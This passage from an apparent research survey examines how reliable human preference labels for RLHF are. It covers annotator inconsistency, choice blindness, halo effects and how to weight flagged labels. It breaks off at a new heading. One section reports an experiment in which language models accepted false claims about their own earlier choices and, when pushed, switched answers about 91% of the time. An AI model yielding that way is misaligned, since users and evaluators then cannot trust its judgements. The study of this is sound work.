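The study's broader estimate, that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, is even less reliable. The researchers matched these pairs by their prompts. They had started their search for repeats with 136 pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Of these, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. PRISM annotators were supposed to score better and worse answers to the same prompt differently, so the 56% probably includes many sound judgements.

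### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test whether rewording a prompt changes the harm score a person gives it. They identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent and compared each annotator's scores within each pair. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing its automatic shutdown.

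The averages suggest that people scored paired prompts differently for different reasons. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22.2% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so people tended to find the first more harmful. They may have reacted to alarming words or seen a real difference between rapidly increasing reactivity and maximising power. A single researcher had decided which prompts were equivalent.

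PluriHarms annotators did not score identical prompts twice, so nobody knows how much their scores would have varied without rewording. If someone's scores for the same prompt can differ by 30 points, a 30-point gap after rewording is no evidence that the wording mattered. Repeating an item should therefore come before rewording it.

### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that removing inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of majority harm verdicts. It is natural to assume that these annotators contradicted themselves, but the study measured something else. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy, it calculated

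inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of their ratings chosen at random.

The ratings within a theme are for different prompts, so someone who sees little harm in asking how a school records grades, but a lot in asking what personal details it keeps, looks less consistent than someone who gives every privacy prompt about the same score. The ratio also varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, as one would expect if it partly measures how much the prompts within a theme differ.

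Dividing by each person's overall variance is meant to allow for differences in how people use the scale, but scores near the top can still distort the ratio. Suppose a lenient annotator gives five serious prompts 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five mild ones 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict annotator makes the same distinctions but adds 30 points to each score, up to the limit of 100, so the serious prompts get 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The ratio for the serious theme is then 0.27 for the lenient annotator and 0.12 for the strict one, which makes the strict annotator look more than twice as consistent. For the mild theme, the lenient annotator looks more consistent, but the difference is smaller (0.27 against 0.37). In a dataset with many prompts near the top of the scale, the limit could explain part of the 13-point gap in harm ratings between the more and less consistent annotators.

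The 18.6% figure is also doubtful. An appendix describes a simulation with panels of five annotators. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure may combine the two counts, which add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

Removing any half of the annotators would probably reverse some close verdicts. A fair comparison would be to remove random halves many times and count the reversals. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the reversals were due to inconsistency.

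### When annotators disagree with one another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement between annotators is not noise at all. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind Community Alignment.) They used MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, including those that its makers had left out because people disagreed too much. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten sources of disagreement, several of which could apply to the same pair:

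| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety of answering | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the AI could do the task | 4% | 4% |
| An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
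| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

By the researchers' count, factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response took 356 words and the other 53, so people might understandably differ over which was better.

The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the AI's responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor. The table has no category for annotators who clicked the wrong button or did not read the responses. The researchers looked for something in each pair that could explain the disagreement, but two responses nearly always differ in length or format. To show that those features caused the disagreements, they would also need to look for them in pairs on which annotators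 agreed.

The amount of disagreement does not settle the question either. If everyone had the same clear preferences but each annotator recorded the wrong one 10% of the time, four annotators would fail to agree on

1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ = 34% of pairs.

For three annotators the figure is 27%. Both figures are close to the rates that Zhang and colleagues observed. Asking the dissenters to label the same comparisons again would distinguish the two explanations. A lone dissenter who had made a random slip would join the majority 90% of the time, while one who really preferred short answers would usually make the same choice again.

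Even so, the categories fit what is known about taste better than the idea that every dissenting vote is a mistake, and treating real disagreement as noise causes problems. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the pooled HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. On average, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most called the pair a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, almost as large as when they agreed. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to favor one side's preferences. Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, so that they can represent divided opinion.

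### Rechecking Anthropic's labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) re-examined HH-RLHF with new annotators. They first scored every comparison with a committee of eight highly ranked reward models. The human label conflicted with the scores of all eight models on 7.1% of comparisons and with those of five to seven models on another 18.7%, so it conflicted with a majority of the committee on more than a quarter of the dataset. That share was 39% in the harmlessness data and 21% in the helpfulness data.

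Yeh and colleagues then took 160 comparisons, 40 from each level of agreement, and had three people judge each one and explain their thinking. Besides choosing a response, these annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad", which the original form did not allow. From the 480 judgements the researchers identified six sources of unreliability, and counted them in three kinds of problem case:

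| Source | All eight models rejected the label | Both responses bad | New annotators disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

All eight models rejected one comparison about a Christmas present for a dog. The original annotator preferred a response that suggested asking the dog what it needed over one that suggested a bed and toys. This looks like a mistake, although the annotator may have preferred the first response because it was funny.

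The 64% applies only to a small group of comparisons, those for which all eight models and most of the new annotators had rejected the original label. Even if 64% of all the labels that the whole committee rejected were mistakes, those mistakes would make up about 4.6% of the dataset. The committee was therefore split on most of the "more than a quarter", and a split committee is not enough evidence to call those labels wrong.

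The last column supports Zhang and colleagues. Differences in taste, criteria or thresholds made up 94% of the sources of disagreement among the new annotators, and mistakes made up 2%. But these annotators had to explain every answer, so they probably made fewer mistakes than people working quickly through thousands of pairs.

Pairs in which both responses are bad are a separate problem. If one response explains how to kill birds and the other how to cheat in an exam, an annotator looking for the harmless one has no good choice. A "both are bad" button on the form would solve this and take very little work to add.

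Yeh and colleagues turned these findings into an automatic method called Source-Aware Cleaning. It reverses every label that all eight models disagree with. In the harmlessness part, it removes comparisons when only one to three models agree with the label, because both responses in these comparisons are often bad. It keeps the rest to preserve differences of opinion. GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts.

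The reversal step is too blunt because some of the labels it reverses reflect taste, and others belong to pairs with no acceptable response, for which the reversed label is no better. The removal step discards 31% of the harmlessness data, including comparisons in which one response really was safer. The researchers' other suggestion, asking the annotator to recheck a label when every model rejects it, is better.

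### Whether to believe the words or the choice

Sometimes an annotator's general statements and choices still conflict after several repeats. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment on whether an AI learns more about a person from their statements or their choices. In it, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. They could look back at their choices while writing, and their bonus might depend on what the AI picked. They then made 13 new choices themselves.

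Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices correctly 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with the person's written instructions, and 74% with their earlier choices. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions, as long as they did not come from the easiest questions.

The instructions seem to have done worse because people had trouble writing them. When Claude wrote instructions based on someone's choices, predictions from them were right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. The disadvantage of written instructions was largest among people whose choices departed most often from standard theories of rational choice, perhaps because their preferences were harder to put into words.

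Choices gave better predictions for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. People could not reliably tell which source worked better for them. When asked which one the AI should use, 56% of people without a tie picked the better one, which is not clearly better than guessing.

The experiment measures how well a person's past choices and instructions each predict their later choices, which gives past choices an advantage. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, so making the same error in both rounds would make a person's past choices look more informative. If their instructions described what they would want after careful thought, the instructions would score worse because they didn't predict the error. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their choices and instructions differ.

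Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, favour principles rather than observed choices, arguing that people are fairly good at stating rules for rational choice but bad at following them. Most people accept that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, yet in experiments they often break this rule, especially when there are many options. An AI trained on such choices would learn the same inconsistencies.

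Their remedy is to skip questions whose answers follow from a person's earlier ones. Someone who has picked A over B and B over C is never asked to compare A and C. This guarantees consistent data, but it also hides mistakes. If the choice of A over B was a slip, the third comparison might have revealed it. To find noise, a project should ask some of these redundant questions.

The critique's own case study also relies on human choices. Rodemann and colleagues compare two ways of generating text from a language model. A measure built on stated principles, which rewards coherence and penalises repetition, scored one method higher, while a measure of similarity to human writing scored the other higher. They side with the principled measure because human evaluators found the method it scored higher more coherent 66% of the time. This shows that stated principles can predict people's judgements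 better than similarity to human writing does, but the comparison still uses those judgements as the standard.

Neither study supports a fixed rule for handling flagged labels. A vague statement such as "accuracy matters most" is weak evidence that dozens of consistent choices are wrong, because people are bad at summarising what they want. A specific reason that fits the response the person didn't choose is much stronger evidence that a single click was a mistake.

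### What counts as an error

Whether a steady, sincere choice can be wrong depends on why the project asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, which he calls extension, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In the second, they provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have the authority to help decide, as representatives of the public, how the AI should behave.

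Suppose an annotator prefers a blunt refusal to a polite one and keeps that preference through every check. If the annotator's role is extension and company policy calls for politeness, the label is wrong and the project can overrule it. If the project wants to know what the public prefers, the label is a correct record of one person's view, even if nine in ten people disagree. If the annotator's role is authority, the label is a vote, and the designers can't discard it just because they dislike it.

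The same quality check can therefore be sensible in one project and harmful in another. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they aligned the forerunner of ChatGPT to their own preferences, and when hiring labellers they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off. That check suits extension, where labellers are meant to judge as the designers would. Coyne argues that it would defeat the purpose of a survey of community standards, because it would remove the people whose views differ from the designers'. Agreement between annotators is useful for factual questions but a poor measure of quality when the aim is to record a range of opinion.

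Anthropic let the workers who produced HH-RLHF decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne therefore reads the project as collecting evidence rather than extending the company's views. If so, a label that contradicts eight reward models may still be what Anthropic asked for. Such a label is easier to call wrong when the chosen response contains a factual error than when it is just shorter or asks a question.

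Many projects leave annotators' role unclear. Annotators who are asked to pick the response that is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" aren't told whether to follow company policy, their own values or what most people think. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. He recommends splitting the work by topic and giving each part the role that suits it. A project could have experts check facts and a representative group judge tone. It could then down-weight an expert who keeps contradicting established facts, but give full weight to someone in the representative group who always prefers blunter answers than the others do.

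## When the stated reasons are themselves unreliable

Flagging mismatches between an annotator's written reason and their recorded choice is useful only if the reason contains information about their judgement that the choice lacks. An annotator who clicks A by mistake and then explains why B is better supplies that information. But they might instead see A marked as their choice and come up with a reason to favour it, which repeats the mistake and makes it look deliberate.

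Annotators can also make the choice they intended but be wrong about why they made it. Someone who tends to prefer whichever response comes second may sincerely write that the second response was clearer. That reason fits the choice, so a reader who predicts the choice from the reason will see no mismatch. Psychologists have produced both problems in experiments.

### Plausible reasons for choosing between identical stockings

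Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

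In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. The word pairs raised the share of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of these explanations may have been correct, since about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway.

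People also named causes that had made no difference. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so both groups may have relied on a general idea of what makes a scene moving.

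Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, and are right when the real cause is both plausible and easy to notice. An annotator who rejects a response for inventing a date will probably say so, but one who picks a response because it came second probably won't. A project therefore still has to check for order effects by swapping the responses.

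The experiments do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in general, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions about what would influence people, though, were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

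### One impression behind several answers

Nisbett and Wilson also showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He behaved warmly in the version half of them saw and coldly in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression changes how people judge separate qualities. Students who saw the cold version thought the reverse had happened, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

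Annotators who like a response may judge it accurate because they like it, then give accuracy as the reason they chose it. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found signs of this by showing crowdworkers two responses from the same model, one of which answered a different prompt. The mismatched response deserved lower scores for relevance, but workers also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it. Neither depends on the prompt, and the instructions asked workers to judge facts in absolute terms.

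In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told language models to write either assertively or cautiously. They compared the errors workers reported with the researchers' own careful annotations of 300 examples for each type of error. Workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the wording was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations are not an unbiased standard, and the models are now old. Still, confident wording could easily have the same effect on annotators today.

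The halo effect can make an annotator's scores, reason and choice agree because one impression produced all three. Suppose someone picks a confident but wrong answer, gives it 5 out of 5 for correctness and writes that it was more accurate. None of the comparisons in the earlier sections would flag this label. The score, reason and choice are not three independent pieces of evidence that the label is right, so the project would have to check the answer's facts to catch the error.

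PRISM offers some evidence that people's stated reasons reflect more than an overall impression. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the reasons people gave had standardised associations of 0.20 to 0.58 with their ratings of the quality they named, but average associations of only 0.00 to 0.07 with their ratings of other qualities. If people had only an overall impression, the two sets of figures should have been similar. However, people gave their reasons and these ratings together, and may have tried to make them match.

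### Explaining a choice that someone did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps they reported noticing later, they detected no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

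People explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and certainty as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect was real, rather than a result of people noticing the swap and being too polite or nervous to mention it.

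If an annotator misclicks, and the next page of the form displays the wrong response as their choice and asks for a reason, they are in the same position as the people holding the wrong photograph.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with AI responses. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs taken from HH-RLHF. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed a single response, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. Workers pointed this out in only 18 of 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four. The justifications for undetected swaps did not differ from genuine ones in length or timing, so filtering for short or hurried answers would not find them.

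Some workers may have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Nine who had not objected to any of their swaps later described the swapping in a questionnaire. If a worker doesn't object, the wrong label stays in the training data whether or not they noticed the swap.

Wu also sorted the justifications by which response they described:

| Justification | Share of swaps | Example | Result of checking the reason |
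| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fits the swapped response | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" | No flag |
| Fits the original choice | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" | Flag |
| Generic | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" | Reader cannot tell |
| Points out the swap | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" | Flag |

A justification does the most harm when it fits the swapped response, because it makes a wrong label look well supported. One worker had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other response in its place, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it for "specific and accurate information". Someone who read only this justification would confidently predict the wrong label.

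Checking the reason works as intended when an annotator doesn't object to the swap but still describes the response they originally preferred. If the justification is generic, the reader can't use it to tell which response the annotator preferred.

A perfect reader would therefore flag 43.5% of the swaps. This is much better than the 9% that workers pointed out themselves, but far below the 90% that the earlier example assumed for accidental clicks. Among the swaps that workers missed and gave a specific justification for, 62% of the justifications still fit the original choice.

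The 43.5% figure is uncertain. The categories cover only swapped choices, so they do not show how often a genuine reason would appear to fit the rejected response. Language models did the initial sorting, and people checked it. Workers also agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, so many pairs may have been close. Someone with no real preference has little reason to notice a swap, and a reversed label on such a pair matters less.

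The form probably made swaps harder to notice because it showed only one response on the justification page, while professional platforms often keep both on screen, as Wu points out. The experiment is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often annotators elsewhere would defend an accidental click, though it does give good reason not to copy the form's design.

### When a language model checks the reasons

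Projects often use a language model to compare stated reasons with choices. Wu tested whether fifteen models could keep track of their own choices. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its answers. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%.

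This was an easy test because the model's first answer was still in the conversation. In a harder version, the first answer contained only the choice, with no reasoning. Four models then accepted the wrong choice significantly more often, with the sharpest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted it in either version.

Direct pressure had a much larger effect. When the message named the model's choice correctly but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Switching may sometimes be reasonable, since another opinion is some evidence when two responses are close in quality, but at that rate the model's own judgement has little effect on its final answer.

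Wu reports that models were more likely to accept a wrong attribution when their preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak when it disagreed with the human label, which does not measure how strongly the model favoured one response.

These figures do not give an error rate for checking annotators' reasons, because the models were asked about their own choices. All fifteen also date from 2024 or 2025. The figures do add to the case for hiding the recorded choice from the reader, since a model may agree with whatever choice the prompt names. A project should also start a new conversation for each reason, so that earlier verdicts cannot influence the next one.

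### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking for a reason may also change the choice. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams. Wilson and Schooler suggested that analysing reasons makes people base their choices on the wrong criteria. In a second study, students choosing college courses also agreed less with expert opinion if they had evaluated every course on a range of attributes.

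An annotator who expects to explain a choice might pick a response with a table over one with a better tone, because "it has a table" is an easy reason to write. The reason would match the choice, but a reward model trained on such choices would learn to value whatever annotators find easiest to describe.

We can't tell from the results on jams and courses how large this effect would be with AI responses. On questions with a definite answer, having to explain a choice could make annotators more careful. The risk is greatest where people judge by feel, as they do with humour or style.

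### How much a flag is worth if reasons are poor

The earlier Bayes example assumed that 20% of labels are wrong, and that reasons conflict with 60% of wrong choices and 10% of right ones. Suppose that they conflict with only 15% of wrong choices. Out of 1,000 labels, the reader would then flag 30 errors and 80 correct choices. The chance that a flagged choice is wrong falls from 60% to

(0.20 × 0.15) / (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.27.

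Dropping the flagged pairs would remove 110 labels and cut the error rate only from 20% to 19%. Rechecking them would find 30 errors, compared with 22 in a random sample of the same size. Finding eight more errors hardly justifies the cost of collecting the reasons.

The 15% is an assumption, but the swapping experiment makes it plausible. If 43.5% of accidental clicks and 10% of sincere mistakes produce a conflicting reason, the overall rate is 15% when accidental clicks make up about 15% of errors, and 18% when they make up a quarter.

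A flag's value depends on the ratio between the two conflict rates. In the original example, reasons conflict with wrong choices six times as often as with right ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 6. Here it multiplies them by only 1.5. If the two rates were equal, a flag would give no information.

A more cautious reader can improve the ratio. If it flagged only 2% of right choices and still caught 15% of wrong ones, 65% of the choices it flagged would be wrong. It would find only 30 of the 200 wrong choices, but its flags would be worth acting on. In practice, greater caution would probably also lower the share of wrong choices it caught.

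### How far the criticism goes

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers in the stockings study may have reported their reasons correctly. People usually examined the stockings from left to right. A shopper who preferred the current pair whenever it seemed no worse than the one before would always end up choosing the last of the four identical pairs. That shopper would be comparing quality, and position would matter only because it set the order of comparison. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and picks Thursday's, where nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

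The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

These arguments defend the shoppers' self-knowledge, but they do less to show that the labels are reliable. An annotator who follows the same rule may honestly report that the second response seemed at least as good, yet would choose the other one if the order were reversed. The choice is still unreliable, and a reader can't detect that from the stated reason.

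The stockings study was also an unusually hard test. The pairs were identical, so any claim that one was better made had to be false. AI responses usually differ in ways that people can notice and describe.

Other experiments have found that people have more insight into their own judgments. Newell and Shanks describe one in which people learned to make predictions from several pieces of information and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each piece. These ratings correlated strongly with the weights that a regression estimated from their predictions. In another, doctors looked at charts of twelve prescribing policies and picked the three closest to their own. Their picks included their actual policy 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, even though they had made the original decisions ten months earlier.

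*Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* reports five studies that compared people's accounts of how they chose with the process inferred from their choices using computational models. People's accuracy varied considerably, but it was often high and exceeded that of informed observers. The options had several distinct attributes, which may be easier to report on than the qualities of two long responses.

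Choice blindness can also decrease when people recall their choice more thoroughly. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the swapped-face experiment with 30 students. For one of the three swaps, the interviewer handed over the photograph face down and helped the student relive the choice before turning it over. The interviewer asked how the student had decided, such as what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never why. Students detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews and 33% without them.

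The 80% includes students who identified the swapped photograph only after the experimenters had revealed the trick. Immediate detection was 32% with the interview and 10% without it. The interviewer knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the questions revealed nothing about the faces, but the interviewer's tone or expression could still have given a hint. The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, so students spent far longer thinking about those choices. No comparison group spent the same time remembering the faces in some other way, so it is unclear how much the particular questions helped.

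No project could spend half an hour on each of thousands of labels. But the interviews took place before students saw the wrong photograph, and an annotation form can use the same order without taking more time.

Some of what people say about AI responses does match how they rate them, as the PRISM requests for shorter or longer answers showed. The reasons people gave there were also fairly stable. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves, the importance people gave a quality in one half correlated with the importance they gave it in the other at 0.55 to 0.76. People could be this consistent because their priorities are steady or because they habitually give the same explanation, so the consistency is weak evidence that any particular reason is true.

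### Collecting reasons that are harder to make up

Annotators should give their reason before they see which response the form recorded. Both responses should stay on screen with neither marked as the choice, so that an accidental click doesn't influence what they write. Newell and Shanks similarly recommend asking people about a decision as soon as possible, while they can see the same information they had when they made it.

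Specific questions would reduce the number of generic reasons, which made up more than a third of the reasons given in the swapping experiment. The form could ask annotators to copy the sentence that mattered most to their choice and mark whether it counted for or against the response it came from, instead of asking why they chose a response. Software can then find which response contains that sentence. If the sentence came from A and counted in A's favour, but the recorded choice is B, the project should ask the annotator again. The form should also ask about any concrete feature the project cares about, such as length.

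Whoever checks the facts should give a source for each error they report. Having one person look for errors and another choose the better response isn't enough, because Hosking and colleagues used different people for the two tasks and assertive wording still affected which errors the checkers found.

Annotators could also write down what a good answer needs before they see either response. For the question about the time in Singapore, they would work out the time themselves. If they later chose a response that gave a different time, their choice would conflict with an answer that neither response could have influenced. Wu recommends fixing criteria before choosing, but did not test this. It should work best for tasks with definite requirements. With a poem, people may discover what they like only by reading, and the jam experiment suggests that listing criteria first could distort the choice,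 so a conflict with the list would be weaker evidence of a mistake.

A project can measure how well its form prevents choice blindness by swapping a few of the annotators' choices in a practice batch and counting how many of their reasons fit the original choice. It should tell annotators about the swaps afterwards and keep the altered labels out of the training data.

Finally, projects should ask for reasons on a random subset of comparisons, and only after the annotator has chosen. The request then can't affect that choice, although people may choose differently once they learn that they might be asked. To test for this, a project could give two randomly assigned groups of annotators the same pairs, and ask one group to explain some of its choices and the other to explain none. With 1,000 independent choices from each group, a difference between 60% and 55% in how often they picked the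 longer response would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Choices by the same person are not fully independent, so a real test would need more choices. Random selection also makes the flag rate among explained choices a fair estimate for the rest of the dataset, which it wouldn't be if annotators explained only the choices they found easy to justify.

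## Turning flags into weights

Most projects cannot recheck every choice they flag, so they have to decide how much influence the unchecked ones should have on training. The options range in sophistication from deleting those pairs to jointly estimating each annotator's reliability and the correct label for every pair.

### Deleting the pair

Deleting a pair loses more information when its flip rate is low. When a reward model scores two responses about equally, a label with flip rate ε carries (1 − 2ε)² times as much information about the score gap as a label that is never flipped. That is 64% for an ε of 0.1, 36% for 0.2 and 4% for 0.4, so deleting a label that is almost as likely to be wrong as right loses very little. But if only 24% of flagged choices are wrong, as in the earlier example with few errors, each one still carries 27% as much information as a clean label, so it is better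 to keep it at a lower weight.

Wang and colleagues deleted HelpSteer2-Preference pairs on which annotators disagreed. Annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the team kept the three closest ratings. They dropped pairs whose three ratings spanned more than two points, such as −1, 2 and 3. This removed 10% of the data. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. These made up 22% of the samples, and 7,118 pairs remained.

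Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule deletes disagreements, so agreement would have risen even if every deleted label had been correct. The increase therefore does not show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

### Removing the annotator

Removing an annotator makes sense if they answer at random, since none of their labels is worth much. It is wasteful if they only make occasional mistakes, and harmful if they just have unusual tastes. Coyne notes that developers select and check annotators in very different ways, and often explain their reasons only partly or not at all.

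One way to find careless annotators is to mix in golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the answers need to be certain and that the questions should look like the other comparisons. They used a reward model to find pairs where one response was clearly better. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs it was most certain about.

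They then tested 90 annotators on Prolific, mixing in golden questions and instructions such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on ordinary comparisons than those who missed at least one. The difference was smaller when annotators were split by whether they followed the instructions. An instruction is easy to spot, so someone can obey it and go back to guessing. But if the reward model used to choose the golden questions is biased towards long answers, the questions will be too. Experts should therefore check the answers, as the researchers suggest.

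Golden questions also give a rough estimate of each annotator's flip rate, ε. Someone who misses 5 out of 50 has an estimated ε of 0.10, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.22. Someone who misses none out of 20 should not get an ε of zero, because their vote would then outweigh everyone else's. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one gives a safer estimate of 1/22, or about 0.045. Ordinary comparisons are harder, so the flip rate on them is probably higher.

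Having an expert check ordinary comparisons takes much more work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated that even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator on three datasets with many close calls. If a careful annotator and an expert each have a 60% chance of preferring the same response, they will agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for an annotator who tosses a coin. The researchers instead recommend asking the same annotator to repeat comparisons, which detects random answers but not consistent mistakes.

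### Softening the label or weighting the loss

A softened label records a probability instead of a definite winner. If Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

The loss on a softened label is lowest when Δ, the preferred response's lead in reward, equals log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 when ε is 0.2. Training raises Δ when it is below that value and lowers it when it is above, which keeps the reward model from becoming too confident. Softening suits pairs on which several annotators disagree, because a four-to-one vote can become a label of 80%.

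Loss weighting multiplies a label's whole contribution to the loss by a number, such as 0.5 for a doubtful label. It suits projects that have some measure of reliability but no calibrated flip rate. Including a pair twice has the same effect as doubling its weight. *RA-DPO* (2026), which trained a model to detect sexism, included pairs twice if at least five in six annotators agreed on them, which turned 5,536 pairs into 8,984 training examples.

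Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting all of an annotator's labels by several consistency checks, such as whether their answers stay the same over time, across wordings and when the order changes. Someone who scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would get a weight of 0.7 if the project averages the scores and 0.3 if it uses the lowest. The lowest is the better choice if failing any one check makes the labels untrustworthy. But a single weight for each annotator also reduces the influence of their sound choices, which flagging individual choices would avoid.

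Wang and colleagues weighted each label by the stated strength of the preference, multiplying the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This raised the reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. Scores rose on difficult conversations (80.3 to 83.5) and safety (90.5 to 93.2) but fell on maths and coding (97.9 to 96.0). Requiring a larger reward gap between the two responses for stronger preferences instead left the overall score at 91.5.

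The improvement barely carried over to chatbots trained directly with DPO, whose score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 52.8 to 52.9. Weighting by strength also makes some labeling errors more harmful, since a reversed label marked "much better" pushes training three times as hard in the wrong direction.

### Deriving a weight for each vote

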